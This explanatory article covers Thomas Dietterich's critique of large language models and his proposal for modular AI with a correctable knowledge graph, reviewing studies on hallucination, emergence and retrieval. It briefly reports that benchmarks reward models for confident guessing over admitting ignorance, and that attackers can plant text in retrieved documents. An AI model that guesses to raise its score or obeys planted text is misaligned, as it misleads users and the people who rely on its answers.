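# Thomas Dietterich's critique of large language models and his proposal for modular AI systems

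## What did Dietterich say about large language models, and about the excitement over them?

Thomas Dietterich is a computer scientist and Distinguished Professor Emeritus at Oregon State University. He is one of the pioneers of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In 2023 and 2024 he toured universities and conferences with a talk called "What's Wrong with Large Language Models and What We Should Be Building Instead". A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and usually then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Dietterich argued that these models are statistical models of knowledge bases, not knowledge bases themselves. A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements that people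 can look up, correct and trace to a source. He thought industry was spending a lot of money to work around the resulting flaws. He wanted researchers to build modular systems instead, with separate components for language, factual knowledge, memory, planning and self-monitoring.

Dietterich took a mathematics degree at Oberlin College in 1977 and a doctorate at Stanford in 1984. Oregon State University's *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*, an announcement of the talk, lists more than 225 refereed publications and a term as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. His research includes ensemble methods, which combine the votes of many models. As a master's student at the University of Illinois, he worked on programs that learn from positive and negative examples. He then joined a group at Stanford that put knowledge into computers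 by hand. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, a podcast interview of March 2026 with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, he recalls that researchers at Stanford interviewed experts and wrote down their knowledge as logical rules. Ed Feigenbaum, who ran the project, had no real interest in learning, and Dietterich felt lonely working on it. He therefore has first-hand experience of both approaches when he calls for explicit stores of facts.

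### What a language model does

In slides for a general audience, *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models*, Dietterich explains the idea with Sherlock Holmes. He counted how often each word occurs in two collections of the stories, then drew words at random in proportion to the counts. The output was gibberish: "Then as nothing my put as shut yourself." When he made each word depend on the two before it, the output came much closer to English, including a remark that someone's "dowry will run to considerably over the telephone directory". Each run of three words in that phrase occurs somewhere in the stories. The phrase stops making sense because the program chose the word after "over the" using only those two words, so the earlier mention of a dowry had no effect on the choice.

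A large language model predicts the next word from the thousands of words before it, using a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each one matters. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its predictions fit a vast body of text that includes Wikipedia, patents, law cases, software and most published books. The model's knowledge of the world is stored in those weights, with no page or table that lists Salem as the capital of Oregon.

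Such models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a user types three film reviews, each marked as favourable or not, and then a fourth without a mark, the model will usually supply the mark.

The model can always produce a next word, even when it has no evidence to base it on. Researchers call the result a hallucination when it is fluent but false or unsupported. In Oberlin College's *Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview with the college's president, Dietterich traces the term to machine translation, where a system would insert something likely that the source text did not mention. He gives a similar example from computer vision, in which a system asked to describe a picture of a bathroom with a sink and a towel rack might also report a mirror that was probably in the room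 but not in the picture.

### The talk and its list of complaints

The earliest version in Dietterich's own list, *Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich*, is from July 4, 2023, for ValgrAI, a graduate programme in Valencia. He spoke at the CODS/COMAD conference in Bangalore on January 5, 2024, and at two of the Indian Institutes of Technology soon after. He gave the talk to the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy on April 19 and to Data Science Africa, in Nyeri, Kenya, on June 6. He thinks the Johns Hopkins version is the best. He also discussed the subject on podcasts, starting with The Gradient's *Thomas Dietterich* (2023) in November 2023. On TWIML's *AI Trends 2024* (2024), in January, he discussed hallucination and the choice between monolithic and modular designs. On Eye on AI (2024), in October, he talked about combining several language models into an ensemble.

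Dietterich's slides from Nyeri, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (2024), begin with what the models do well. They answer questions across a wide range of human knowledge, and he calls them "Our first case of creating a broadly-knowledgeable AI system". They also summarize and revise documents, write code from descriptions in English, and learn new tasks from a few examples. This is a large concession from someone who did his doctorate among people who entered expertise by hand, rule by rule.

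Then come the complaints:

- The models give false and self-contradictory answers. Dietterich cites a hallucination rate of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-4 on adversarial questions, which are questions designed to trip a model up.
- They produce dangerous and socially unacceptable text, such as racist rants and instructions for committing crimes.
- Training, retraining and running them is extremely expensive, and nobody can easily update what they know, because the facts sit in the weights.
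- There is no easy way to find out which source documents lie behind an answer.
- Their non-linguistic knowledge is poor. His example is a test of GPT-3 on spatial reasoning.
- Dialogues with them can go "off the rails".
- They plan and reason badly.

Some of these complaints are about how large language models are built. The models store facts in their weights, which makes a single fact awkward to correct, and this was true of every large language model of the time, however good. Other complaints are about how particular models behaved at particular times. The spatial test and the offensive output on his slide both date from December 2022, and Dietterich notes beside the offensive output that the problem "appears to have been fixed subsequently". The 40% figure is for GPT-4 on hard questions and should not be read as the error rate in ordinary conversation. A better model could fix the bad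 behaviour without any change in how it is built, so counting flaws is a poor way to judge his case.

Dietterich grants that some of the repairs companies were trying had benefits. He says that fetching documents for the model to consult before it answers reduces hallucination and lets a developer update the documents without retraining the model. Training on human ratings makes toxic output rarer. But he objects that the repairs leave the causes in place. For example, he writes that neither of two methods for making a model's answers more consistent addresses the source of the inconsistency.

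### His view of the hype

Dietterich was discussing AI hype well before ChatGPT. In TWIML's 2019 episode *What Does it Mean for a Machine to “Understand”?*, he and the host talked about what the programme calls the "hype engine" around even slight advances, though the phrase may not be his. He also held that machines understand some things, since he counted even very narrow examples as understanding.

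By 2024 Dietterich had summed up his view as "AI is far from being solved", one of the four take-home messages of his talk. This is compatible with everything he grants about the models. He was denying only that scaling them up would be enough to solve AI.

Dietterich's caution about products comes partly from having built one. He tells Mitchell that around 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding a software assistant that would manage a calendar, take notes in meetings and pick out action items. By his recollection, the agency spent more than $100 million on it over five years. Dietterich managed the seventeen subcontracts on learning. The work led to a company, Smart Desktop, whose software gathered each project's files, emails and web pages in one place. The software made for lovely demonstrations, but it failed. It did not help with the rest of users' workflow,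 which Dietterich compares to having "really beautiful forks" and no other utensils. Users also had to keep telling the program which task they were on, and the benefit did not justify the effort.

Dietterich applies the lesson to today's AI agents. A tool that supports a quarter of someone's work, and makes mistakes that the person must catch, may not be worth having even if the demonstration is superb. His slogan for this is "machine learning means always having to say you're sorry". He also says, though, that large language models have since delivered many of the things DARPA wanted. His doubt is about the burden a new tool puts on its users, which can be small enough for the tool to be worth using.

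Dietterich also somewhat oversold his own proposal. According to the abstract in the Oregon State announcement, the modular alternative "can address all of the shortcomings of LLMs". But in the Nyeri slides he marks non-linguistic knowledge as "Unaddressed" by the design and warns at the end that many details remain to be worked out.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Much of the excitement in 2022 and 2023 was about emergent capabilities, abilities said to be absent in smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Dietterich writes of "surprising capabilities" in the Nyeri slides, but he doesn't take a position there, in the 2025 slides, or in the interviews with Mitchell and Oberlin's president on whether any ability is emergent in this sense. The dispute over emergence still matters to his case, because if new abilities appear unpredictably with each increase in size, the next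 increase might remove the flaws on his list, and there would be less reason to build something else.

The claim goes back to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted scores on various tasks against the size of the model or the computation used to train it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, smaller models scored close to zero or no better than chance, but scores rose sharply above a certain size. They argued that nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

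Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford answered in 2023 that the jumps come from the scoring. Koyejo argues in TWIML's *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024) that nonlinear measures of performance create the illusion of a sudden gain, while linear measures of the same models show smooth improvement. For example, suppose the right answer to an arithmetic problem has ten digits, the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors in different digits are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰.

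| Accuracy per digit | Digits right on average, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

The number of correct digits rises steadily, but if a researcher gives credit only for perfect answers, the scores stay near zero and then rise sharply.

This is surely right as a point about measurement, but it is less clear that it makes emergence an illusion, because people often care about all-or-nothing scoring. A bank has no use for a ten-digit sum with nine correct digits, and a program with one broken line may not run. For the user, the move from 0.1% to 35% is a real change from useless to sometimes useful. The change is no longer mysterious, though, since anyone tracking accuracy per digit could have seen it coming.

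The stronger answer comes from experiment. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text rather than by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold. The pattern remained when the researchers switched to scores that give partial credit, so the choice of score cannot account for every jump.

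In 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two camps in work on how emergent abilities scale. They trained the same kind of model many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into successes and failures with little in between, and the odds of success rose smoothly with model size. But a laboratory that can afford only one run at each size will see a sudden jump in performance at the size where a run first happens to succeed.

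Language models' failures on all-or-nothing tests in 2023 were weak evidence that the limits on Dietterich's list were permanent, because the models' accuracy on individual steps may have been improving all along. This matters most for planning and arithmetic, where one wrong step spoils the result.

### What he said in 2025 and 2026

On September 10, 2025, Dietterich spoke to a general audience in Chicago. His slides advised them to "Never Trust an LLM Output" and, for anything important, to check the links that Google and Bing provide. The same slides called the models a "Giant improvement on earlier language models" and asked whether ChatGPT might serve as an approximate knowledge base and replace Wikipedia. He still showed the 40% hallucination figure for GPT-4, but OpenAI had published it in March 2023, so it was not evidence about the models his listeners were using.

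By 2025, Dietterich had softened two of his earlier complaints. In 2024 he saw no easy way to trace an answer to its sources. The next year he acknowledged that Microsoft and Google could sometimes link to supporting documents, though a standard model still could not identify the training texts behind its output. He was also less worried about cost. In the Oberlin interview, which mentions GPT-5 and so dates from August 2025 or later, he calls the early 2020s a "brute-force period" when hardly anyone paid attention to efficiency. He expects the environmental problem to partly solve itself because the companies pay the electricity bills, but he cautions that demand may grow to use up the savings, as traffic fills a widened freeway.

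His view of the underlying method, however, sounds harsher in the two interviews than in the talk. He tells both interviewers that machine learning is in a crisis in the sense described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which Dietterich had read as an undergraduate. In Kuhn's account, a field works within a shared framework until it accumulates failures that the framework cannot explain, and then becomes ready for a new framework. Dietterich argues that industry has paid for as big a trial of statistical learning as any researcher could have hoped for, and that the result is "just not good enough".

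Dietterich thinks that large language models fail to generalize. He compares them to kernel methods, an older technique that predicts the answer for a new case from its similarity to the training examples. These methods work well on cases close to the training examples and badly on cases far from them. In about 1998 Dietterich asked the statistician Leo Breiman when it is safe to extrapolate beyond the data, and Breiman said, "don't". Dietterich points out that scientists do extrapolate, because they find relationships that hold far outside the cases they have studied. He thinks that language models can state such relationships but cannot apply them.

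One of his two examples is multiplication. He says that a model trained on problems of up to eight digits cannot do sixteen or thirty-two digits, however many examples it has seen. He cites no study for this in the interview, and it is weaker evidence than he takes it to be, for the reason given in the discussion of emergence. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes *n*² single-digit products. Imagine a clerk who knows the method perfectly but gets one product in a hundred wrong. Even if the clerk makes no mistakes in addition, only 53% of the eight-digit problems come out right, along with 8% of the sixteen-digit problems and about three in 100,000 of the thirty-two-digit ones. So a collapse on long problems can come from small slips as well as from a missing rule. To tell which, one would have to check whether accuracy on the single steps also falls once the problems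 are longer than those in training.

Dietterich's other example is chess. He tells Mitchell that a model will recite the rules and correctly judge whether a given move is legal, but then make illegal moves when it plays. He tells Oberlin's president simply that the models can't play chess. That claim was too strong even in 2023, when Nicholas Carlini reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at the level of a skilled amateur. Dietterich concedes to Mitchell that developers could train a model to play. But he argues that a model should not need this training if it can already state the rules, and a model that learned chess from thousands of recorded games does not refute that argument.

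These ideas were not entirely new. The outline of the 2023 episode of The Gradient already lists the limits of statistical learning without causal reasoning, more than an hour before the conversation reaches the talk. But Dietterich's emphasis has changed. In 2024 he mostly called for keeping facts and language in separate parts of the system. The modular design does not come up in the later interviews, where he puts his hopes in methods that learn causes and in systems that can assess how trustworthy their sources are and give reasons for their conclusions. He tells Oberlin's president that the field may need a "fundamentally different way" of building AI.

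Dietterich also deals with hallucinations as chair of the computer science section of arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before publication. On May 14, 2026, he announced arXiv's penalties for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. They face a one-year ban, 404 Media reported, and one made-up reference is enough to incur it, according to Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026). He reasoned that if the authors plainly did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Authors may still use language models, but they are responsible for whatever the models write.

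## Why does he think language models get facts wrong?

Dietterich argues that large language models give false answers mainly because they are probabilistic models of a knowledge base, not knowledge bases themselves. In the Nyeri slides, he compares this with ordinary databases, where engineers use statistical models for supporting tasks. Such a model can flag an age of 2023 as a probable typing error, or estimate how many rows one step of a query will produce so that the software can choose a fast way to run the query. Nobody would use it to look up a particular customer's age.

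### The missing executive

His worked example is a table of four executives.

| Name | State |
|---|---|
| Phil Knight | Oregon |
| Mark Zuckerberg | California |
| Sundar Pichai | California |
| Marc Benioff | California |

Dietterich then asks which state Karen Lynch works in. Lynch is not in the table, so the database returns "unknown". A statistical model of the table records only that three in four executives work in California, so it returns California with 75% probability and Oregon with 25%. The correct answer is Rhode Island, where Lynch was running the pharmacy company CVS Health.

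The two probabilities describe the table correctly, and anyone betting on a name drawn at random from it should bet on California. The falsehood arises when a program prints the likelier answer, "Karen Lynch works in California", as a fact. A program with the same numbers could print "probably California, but there is no record of this person", so the example doesn't prove that a statistical model has to assert falsehoods.

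The analogy also leaves out how much text a language model is trained on. Plenty about Lynch was online by 2024, and a model trained on it may well have learned the right answer. The comparison with the four-row table fits best for people and events that the training text hardly mentions.

### Could a model learn to say "I don't know"?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of why models guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, produces errors even if every sentence in that text is true.

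Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognizing them. Imagine a judge who sees a mixture of true statements and plausible false ones, half of each, and has to sort them. A language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate ≥ 2 × (the judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

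The error rate on the left is how often the model produces a false statement. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small. |V|/|E| is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the judge can only guess and will be wrong about half the time. The model will then be wrong nearly every time it names a date.

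This leads to a rule of thumb based on an estimate by Alan Turing. The chance that the next case will be something new is roughly the share of cases so far that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

Turing's estimate also improves on the model in Dietterich's example, which gives Rhode Island zero probability. California appears three times in his table and Oregon once, so one row in four holds a state that appears only once. The estimate therefore gives a 25% chance that the next executive works in a state outside the table. Four rows are far too few to trust that number, but a good statistical model would have given Rhode Island some probability.

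*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out an oddity in the framework that Kalai and Vempala used for an earlier version of this result. The framework defines a fact as anything in the source documents, with no separate notion of truth, so the true statement about Rhode Island would count as a hallucination for a model of documents that never mention Lynch.

The first stage explains where a model's false answers come from. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the model giving those answers instead of admitting ignorance. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

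They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Suppose a model thinks California is 75% likely to be correct. Under the usual marking, that guess earns 0.75 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so the guess averages 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 points and the model scores better by abstaining. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point and the guess averages half a point.

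So a model can learn to abstain, and the contrast in Dietterich's example comes partly from how developers train and score their models. But how well abstaining works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. The model in his example is 75% sure of California for no good reason, so with the 50% threshold it would still give the wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues also note that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It needs only a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. They use this example to show that hallucination is avoidable, but it also illustrates a drawback of Dietterich's database. His database doesn't contain Lynch's workplace either, and it can't make a useful guess.

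### Rare tasks and rare answers

Dietterich's best-known number, the 40% hallucination rate, comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Two of the report's tests used adversarial material. In one, OpenAI asked its own questions in nine subject areas and compared the answers with ideal human ones. The other was TruthfulQA, a public test in which a model has to tell true statements from tempting false ones. The 40% probably comes from TruthfulQA, where GPT-4 scored about 60%. If so, "hallucination rate" is imprecise, because many of the false answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, and a model that repeats one is copying its training text rather than inventing a fact to fill a gap.

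His other main evidence is better suited to the argument. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system built to predict internet text should do best where the text is common, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
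| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter | 82% (shift of one) | 2% (shift of two) |
| Decode a shift of thirteen | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely sentence) |
| Sort a list of words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Give a public figure's birthday | 99% (often mentioned online) | 23% (seldom mentioned) |

A shift of two is barely harder than a shift of one, but people write about it much less. The sorting test used numbers as a control. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%, so the difficulty with words did not come from reversing the order.

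When counting letters, GPT-4 correctly answered 30 for a list of 30 but also answered 30 for a list of 29. Its accuracy was more closely related to how often a number appears on the web than to the number's size. When decoding, the models also replaced unlikely words with more likely ones, such as "otters" with "others". Dietterich calls this "auto-correcting the world".

His slide shows the sorting, cipher and counting results. These support the claim that language models are biased toward likely text, but all three tasks can be solved from the prompt alone, so a store of facts would not help. He leaves off the birthday results, which are much closer to the case of Karen Lynch. Every birthday in the test was on Wikipedia, but GPT-4 still missed most of them for the least-mentioned people.

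In his later slides, Dietterich adds an example of his own, which he calls "popularity bias". In 2024 he asked ChatGPT how many grazing animals lived in South America before Columbus, and it answered with an estimate of the human population. He suspects this is because people ask about the human population much more often.

The weakness on rare tasks shrank quickly. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. When asked to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, GPT-4 had scored only 3%, and o1 scored 99.9%. But o1's accuracy on a cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Failure on unusual tasks was therefore largely a fault of the 2023 models, but the bias towards likely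 answers persisted after developers first changed how they trained them.

### The repairs he found wanting

The main fix available was retrieval-augmented generation. A program uses the question to search a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Dietterich says this reduces hallucinations, makes knowledge easier to update, and lets users trace an answer to its source documents. He adds that in a system called RETRO, the network could be ten times smaller. But he objects that knowledge left in the weights can interfere with the retrieved information. If a retrieved page names a company's new chief executive, for example, the model may still produce the old one. An attacker can also manipulate the answer by planting text in the documents.

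He takes his figures on the method from Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each of four products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Thirty-four people checked the answers against the cited web pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

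Dietterich inverts these figures, writing that 48.5% of sentences "are not fully supported by retrieved documents" and that 25.5% of cited documents "are irrelevant". The first statement is nearly right, but Liu and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each sentence, so a sentence with no citation failed even if the engine had found a page that supported it. They also wanted a source for everything, including "The Pope is Catholic", and they warn that verifiability is not the same as truth, so the 48.5% is not an error rate. YouChat also pulled the average down a long way, since its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences, while the other three products averaged 65%.

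The second statement is too strong. A citation could fail because the page supported only part of the sentence and the other citations did not supply the rest, but that page may still be highly relevant. An accurate citation could also point to an irrelevant page. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. It cited them accurately, but the pages were largely irrelevant to the question. Dietterich could fairly say that a quarter of the citations did not adequately support their sentences, which is still a serious problem.

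Another repair uses logic to make a model's answers consistent. A program asks the model several related questions and passes the answers to a MaxSAT solver, which finds the set of beliefs that breaks the fewest or least important constraints. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to "Lynch works in California", 90% to "Lynch runs CVS Health" and 80% to "CVS Health's chief executive works in Rhode Island". The three cannot all be true if Lynch works in only one state, so the solver drops the California claim, which has the lowest confidence. But if the model had given "Lynch runs CVS Health" only 40%, the solver would have dropped that claim and kept the California one, making the answers consistent but false.

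Self-refinement asks the model to criticize its own answer and then improve it. The same weights produce both the answer and the criticism, so this cannot supply a fact the model lacks. The objection that both methods leave the cause of errors in place is right for missing facts but too broad for errors in reasoning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and found one. A program that detects contradictions can also warn the user that the model is probably guessing.

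### Accuracy, citation and updating in 2026

Web search has nearly solved the problem of factual errors on short questions with well-documented answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of brief factual questions. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room to improve.

They built a harder test to see how often models still get facts wrong. It has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, many of them about obscure material, and each is followed by further questions. Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and a claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. About 60% of claims by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed without web search, and about 30% failed with it. The conversations were deliberately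 difficult, and Anthropic has since replaced the model. The rates also depend on an automated judge, which agreed with human checkers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

The failures that remained with search were often the kind Liu and colleagues had found three years earlier, in which a model cites a real and suitable source but attributes something to it that it does not contain. Readers therefore still have to open the source, even though links have become easy to get. In one answer, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

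Progress without search has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, and the best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invention per package named, but the smallest share of responses containing an invented package, because it refused to answer nearly a third of the requests.

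Dietterich's criticism has held up best on the problem of updating facts. CVS Health replaced Lynch in October 2024, a few months after the talk in Nyeri. In a knowledge base, someone would only have to change one row. A language model has no separate entry for the fact, so a developer has to train the model on new text, and the change may not reach every question that depends on it. Kalai and colleagues list the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", among the known sources of error. They also cite an experiment in which further training on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

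Giving a language model access to search avoids the need to retrain it, but its answers can still be out of date. For the 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. The tools gave about ten citations per answer across the whole project, so a lack of sources did not cause the errors.

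According to Gardner, roughly a third of Claude's answers about voting were faulty, compared with roughly a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Either way, differences this large suggest that much of the error comes from how a company builds its product around the model.

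Voting deadlines suit Dietterich's kind of remedy because election officials already publish the right answers. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally draw on a curated and verified database. But he also asked what voters would do otherwise, since few will spend hours in a county clerk's office. A year earlier, he would have told them to rely on an internet search rather than AI tools, but the tools had since become more accurate.

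## What does he want built instead, and has anyone built it?

Dietterich wants to divide the work of a large language model among eight components and keep the facts in a store that people can read and correct. Researchers have since built working versions of the fact store in small models, but only separate pieces of the rest of the design exist.

In the Nyeri slides, Dietterich names the components and lists the benefits he expects. He does not define every component or match each one to a flaw, so some of the pairings below are inferences from his complaints.

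| Component | Job | Flaw it should cure |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and generation | Reads the user's words and writes the reply | None named |
| Common-sense knowledge | Holds everyday knowledge | None named |
| Factual world knowledge | Holds facts that people can look up and change | Hallucination, inconsistency, costly updates, missing sources |
| Episodic memory | Records and recalls past events | None named |
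| Situation model | Tracks the goals, plans and beliefs of both parties | Dialogues that go "off the rails" |
| Planning | Works out sequences of actions | Poor planning |
| Formal reasoning | Draws conclusions by strict rules | Poor reasoning |
| Metacognition | Monitors the output and coordinates the other parts | Dangerous or offensive text |

It is unclear whether the design is meant to fix poor planning, because Dietterich lists "Planning failures" separately from the non-linguistic knowledge that he marks as unaddressed. *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence After ChatGTP* (2025), a blog summary of the Johns Hopkins talk, lists the integration of perception, planning and memory among the open questions.

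### The argument from the brain

Dietterich notes beside his diagram that different brain regions seem to handle these functions. His source is *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes two kinds of skill. Formal competence means getting the language right, as in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional competence means using language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, and an understanding of the situation and other people.

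There is strong evidence that the human brain handles language separately from reasoning and factual knowledge. A network of brain areas, usually on the left side, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code or listen to music. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia can still speak, but they struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures.

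It doesn't follow that engineers should build the functions separately. Mahowald and colleagues grant that a system without modules could in principle behave the same way, and they say it is speculation that models need separate mechanisms. They are also interested in models that use language as humans do, while Dietterich mainly wants answers that are true and easy to correct. Their account doesn't match his diagram exactly, either. They treat factual and common-sense knowledge together, and they describe a brain network for thinking about other people's minds, which has no separate component in his design.

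They also point out that modules could emerge in training without anyone designing them. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such a division in five models. For each of ten tasks, they found the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone. The parts for grammar-like tasks overlapped little with those for reasoning and factual tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single language region like the brain's. However, a part that handled one grammar-like task did better on other grammar-like tasks than on reasoning and factual ones, which suggests some separation.

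Later work has not settled whether large language models develop a modular structure. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they do. But *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Cohere's Command A+, a model with 128 specialized subnetworks called experts, and found that most of their apparent modularity disappeared under causal tests.

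The brain evidence therefore shows that a modular system can work, but little more. Dietterich's better argument is the practical one that people can correct a fact stored in a table.

### From a sentence to a graph

Dietterich works out the factual component in the most detail. He wants a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples that each link two things by a named relation. His example is a passage from Wikipedia about KTNV-TV, a television station in Las Vegas. It says that the station is affiliated with the ABC network and that the E. W. Scripps Company owns it alongside another station, KMCC. The main triples are:

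| Thing | Relation | Thing |
|---|---|---|
| KTNV-TV | instance of | television station |
| KTNV-TV | affiliated with | ABC |
| KTNV-TV | owner | E. W. Scripps Company |
| KMCC | instance of | television station |
| KMCC | owner | E. W. Scripps Company |

To produce these, a program has to work out that "It" at the start of the second sentence means KTNV, and that "alongside" means KMCC is a Scripps station too. It also needs consistent names for relations. If one article yields "owner" and another yields "belongs to", a search for the first will miss the second. Engineers call the agreed list of categories and relations an ontology, and Dietterich wants one that can grow. Information is lost even from this short passage. Dietterich's drawing of the graph leaves out Las Vegas, so a system that relied on it could not report where the station is.

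The language model sits between the user's text and the reply. It sends queries and updates to the graph and receives answers. When it reads the Wikipedia passage, it sends the new triples as updates. If a user later asks which network KTNV belongs to, the model sends a query with the station and the relation filled in, receives "ABC", and puts the answer into a sentence. If the station changes networks, someone replaces one triple.

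Dietterich wants to train the two together, or "end to end", so that the model learns both what to store and what to look up from how well it produces the right text. A model that had stored KTNV's affiliation would be better at predicting "ABC" in a later article, so training would reward it for storing the fact. This is hard because ordinary training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights and relies on each one changing the error slightly. A lookup returns either one row or another, so a tiny adjustment usually changes nothing. Dietterich does not give a method for solving this problem.

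### Another NELL

Tom Mitchell, who later interviewed Dietterich for the Stanford podcast, led an earlier attempt to fill such a graph automatically. The project, NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), ran at Carnegie Mellon from 2010 to 2018. It read web pages, extracted triples and weighed the evidence for and against each one. It also extended its starting ontology and inferred new relations and the kinds of things each could link.

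NELL learned from its own earlier conclusions, so its mistakes led to more mistakes. In 2010 Andrew Carlson and colleagues on the project reported that it had collected about 242,000 beliefs in 67 days, and they estimated that 74% were correct. Estimated accuracy fell from 90% for beliefs from the first third of the run to 57% for those from the last third. For example, the program classified internet cookies as baked goods, then began to classify computer files as baked goods too, because people delete both.

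Dietterich writes, "It is time for another NELL, but using LLMs!" A language model is much less likely to confuse the two kinds of cookie, because it uses the whole sentence. It can also propose names for relations and merge those that mean the same thing.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell built something close to this, which they describe in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents and trained a smaller model on the results. The smaller model then marked the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which produced 54.6 million triples.

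They then trained new language models on the marked text, where each fact appeared as a lookup followed by its value. Training did not score the model on predicting the value, so it learned to look up Napoleon's birthplace without being trained to memorize it. When the model is used, it writes a query and a program returns the stored entry closest in meaning, so a lookup can work even if the query and the entry use different names for the same relation.

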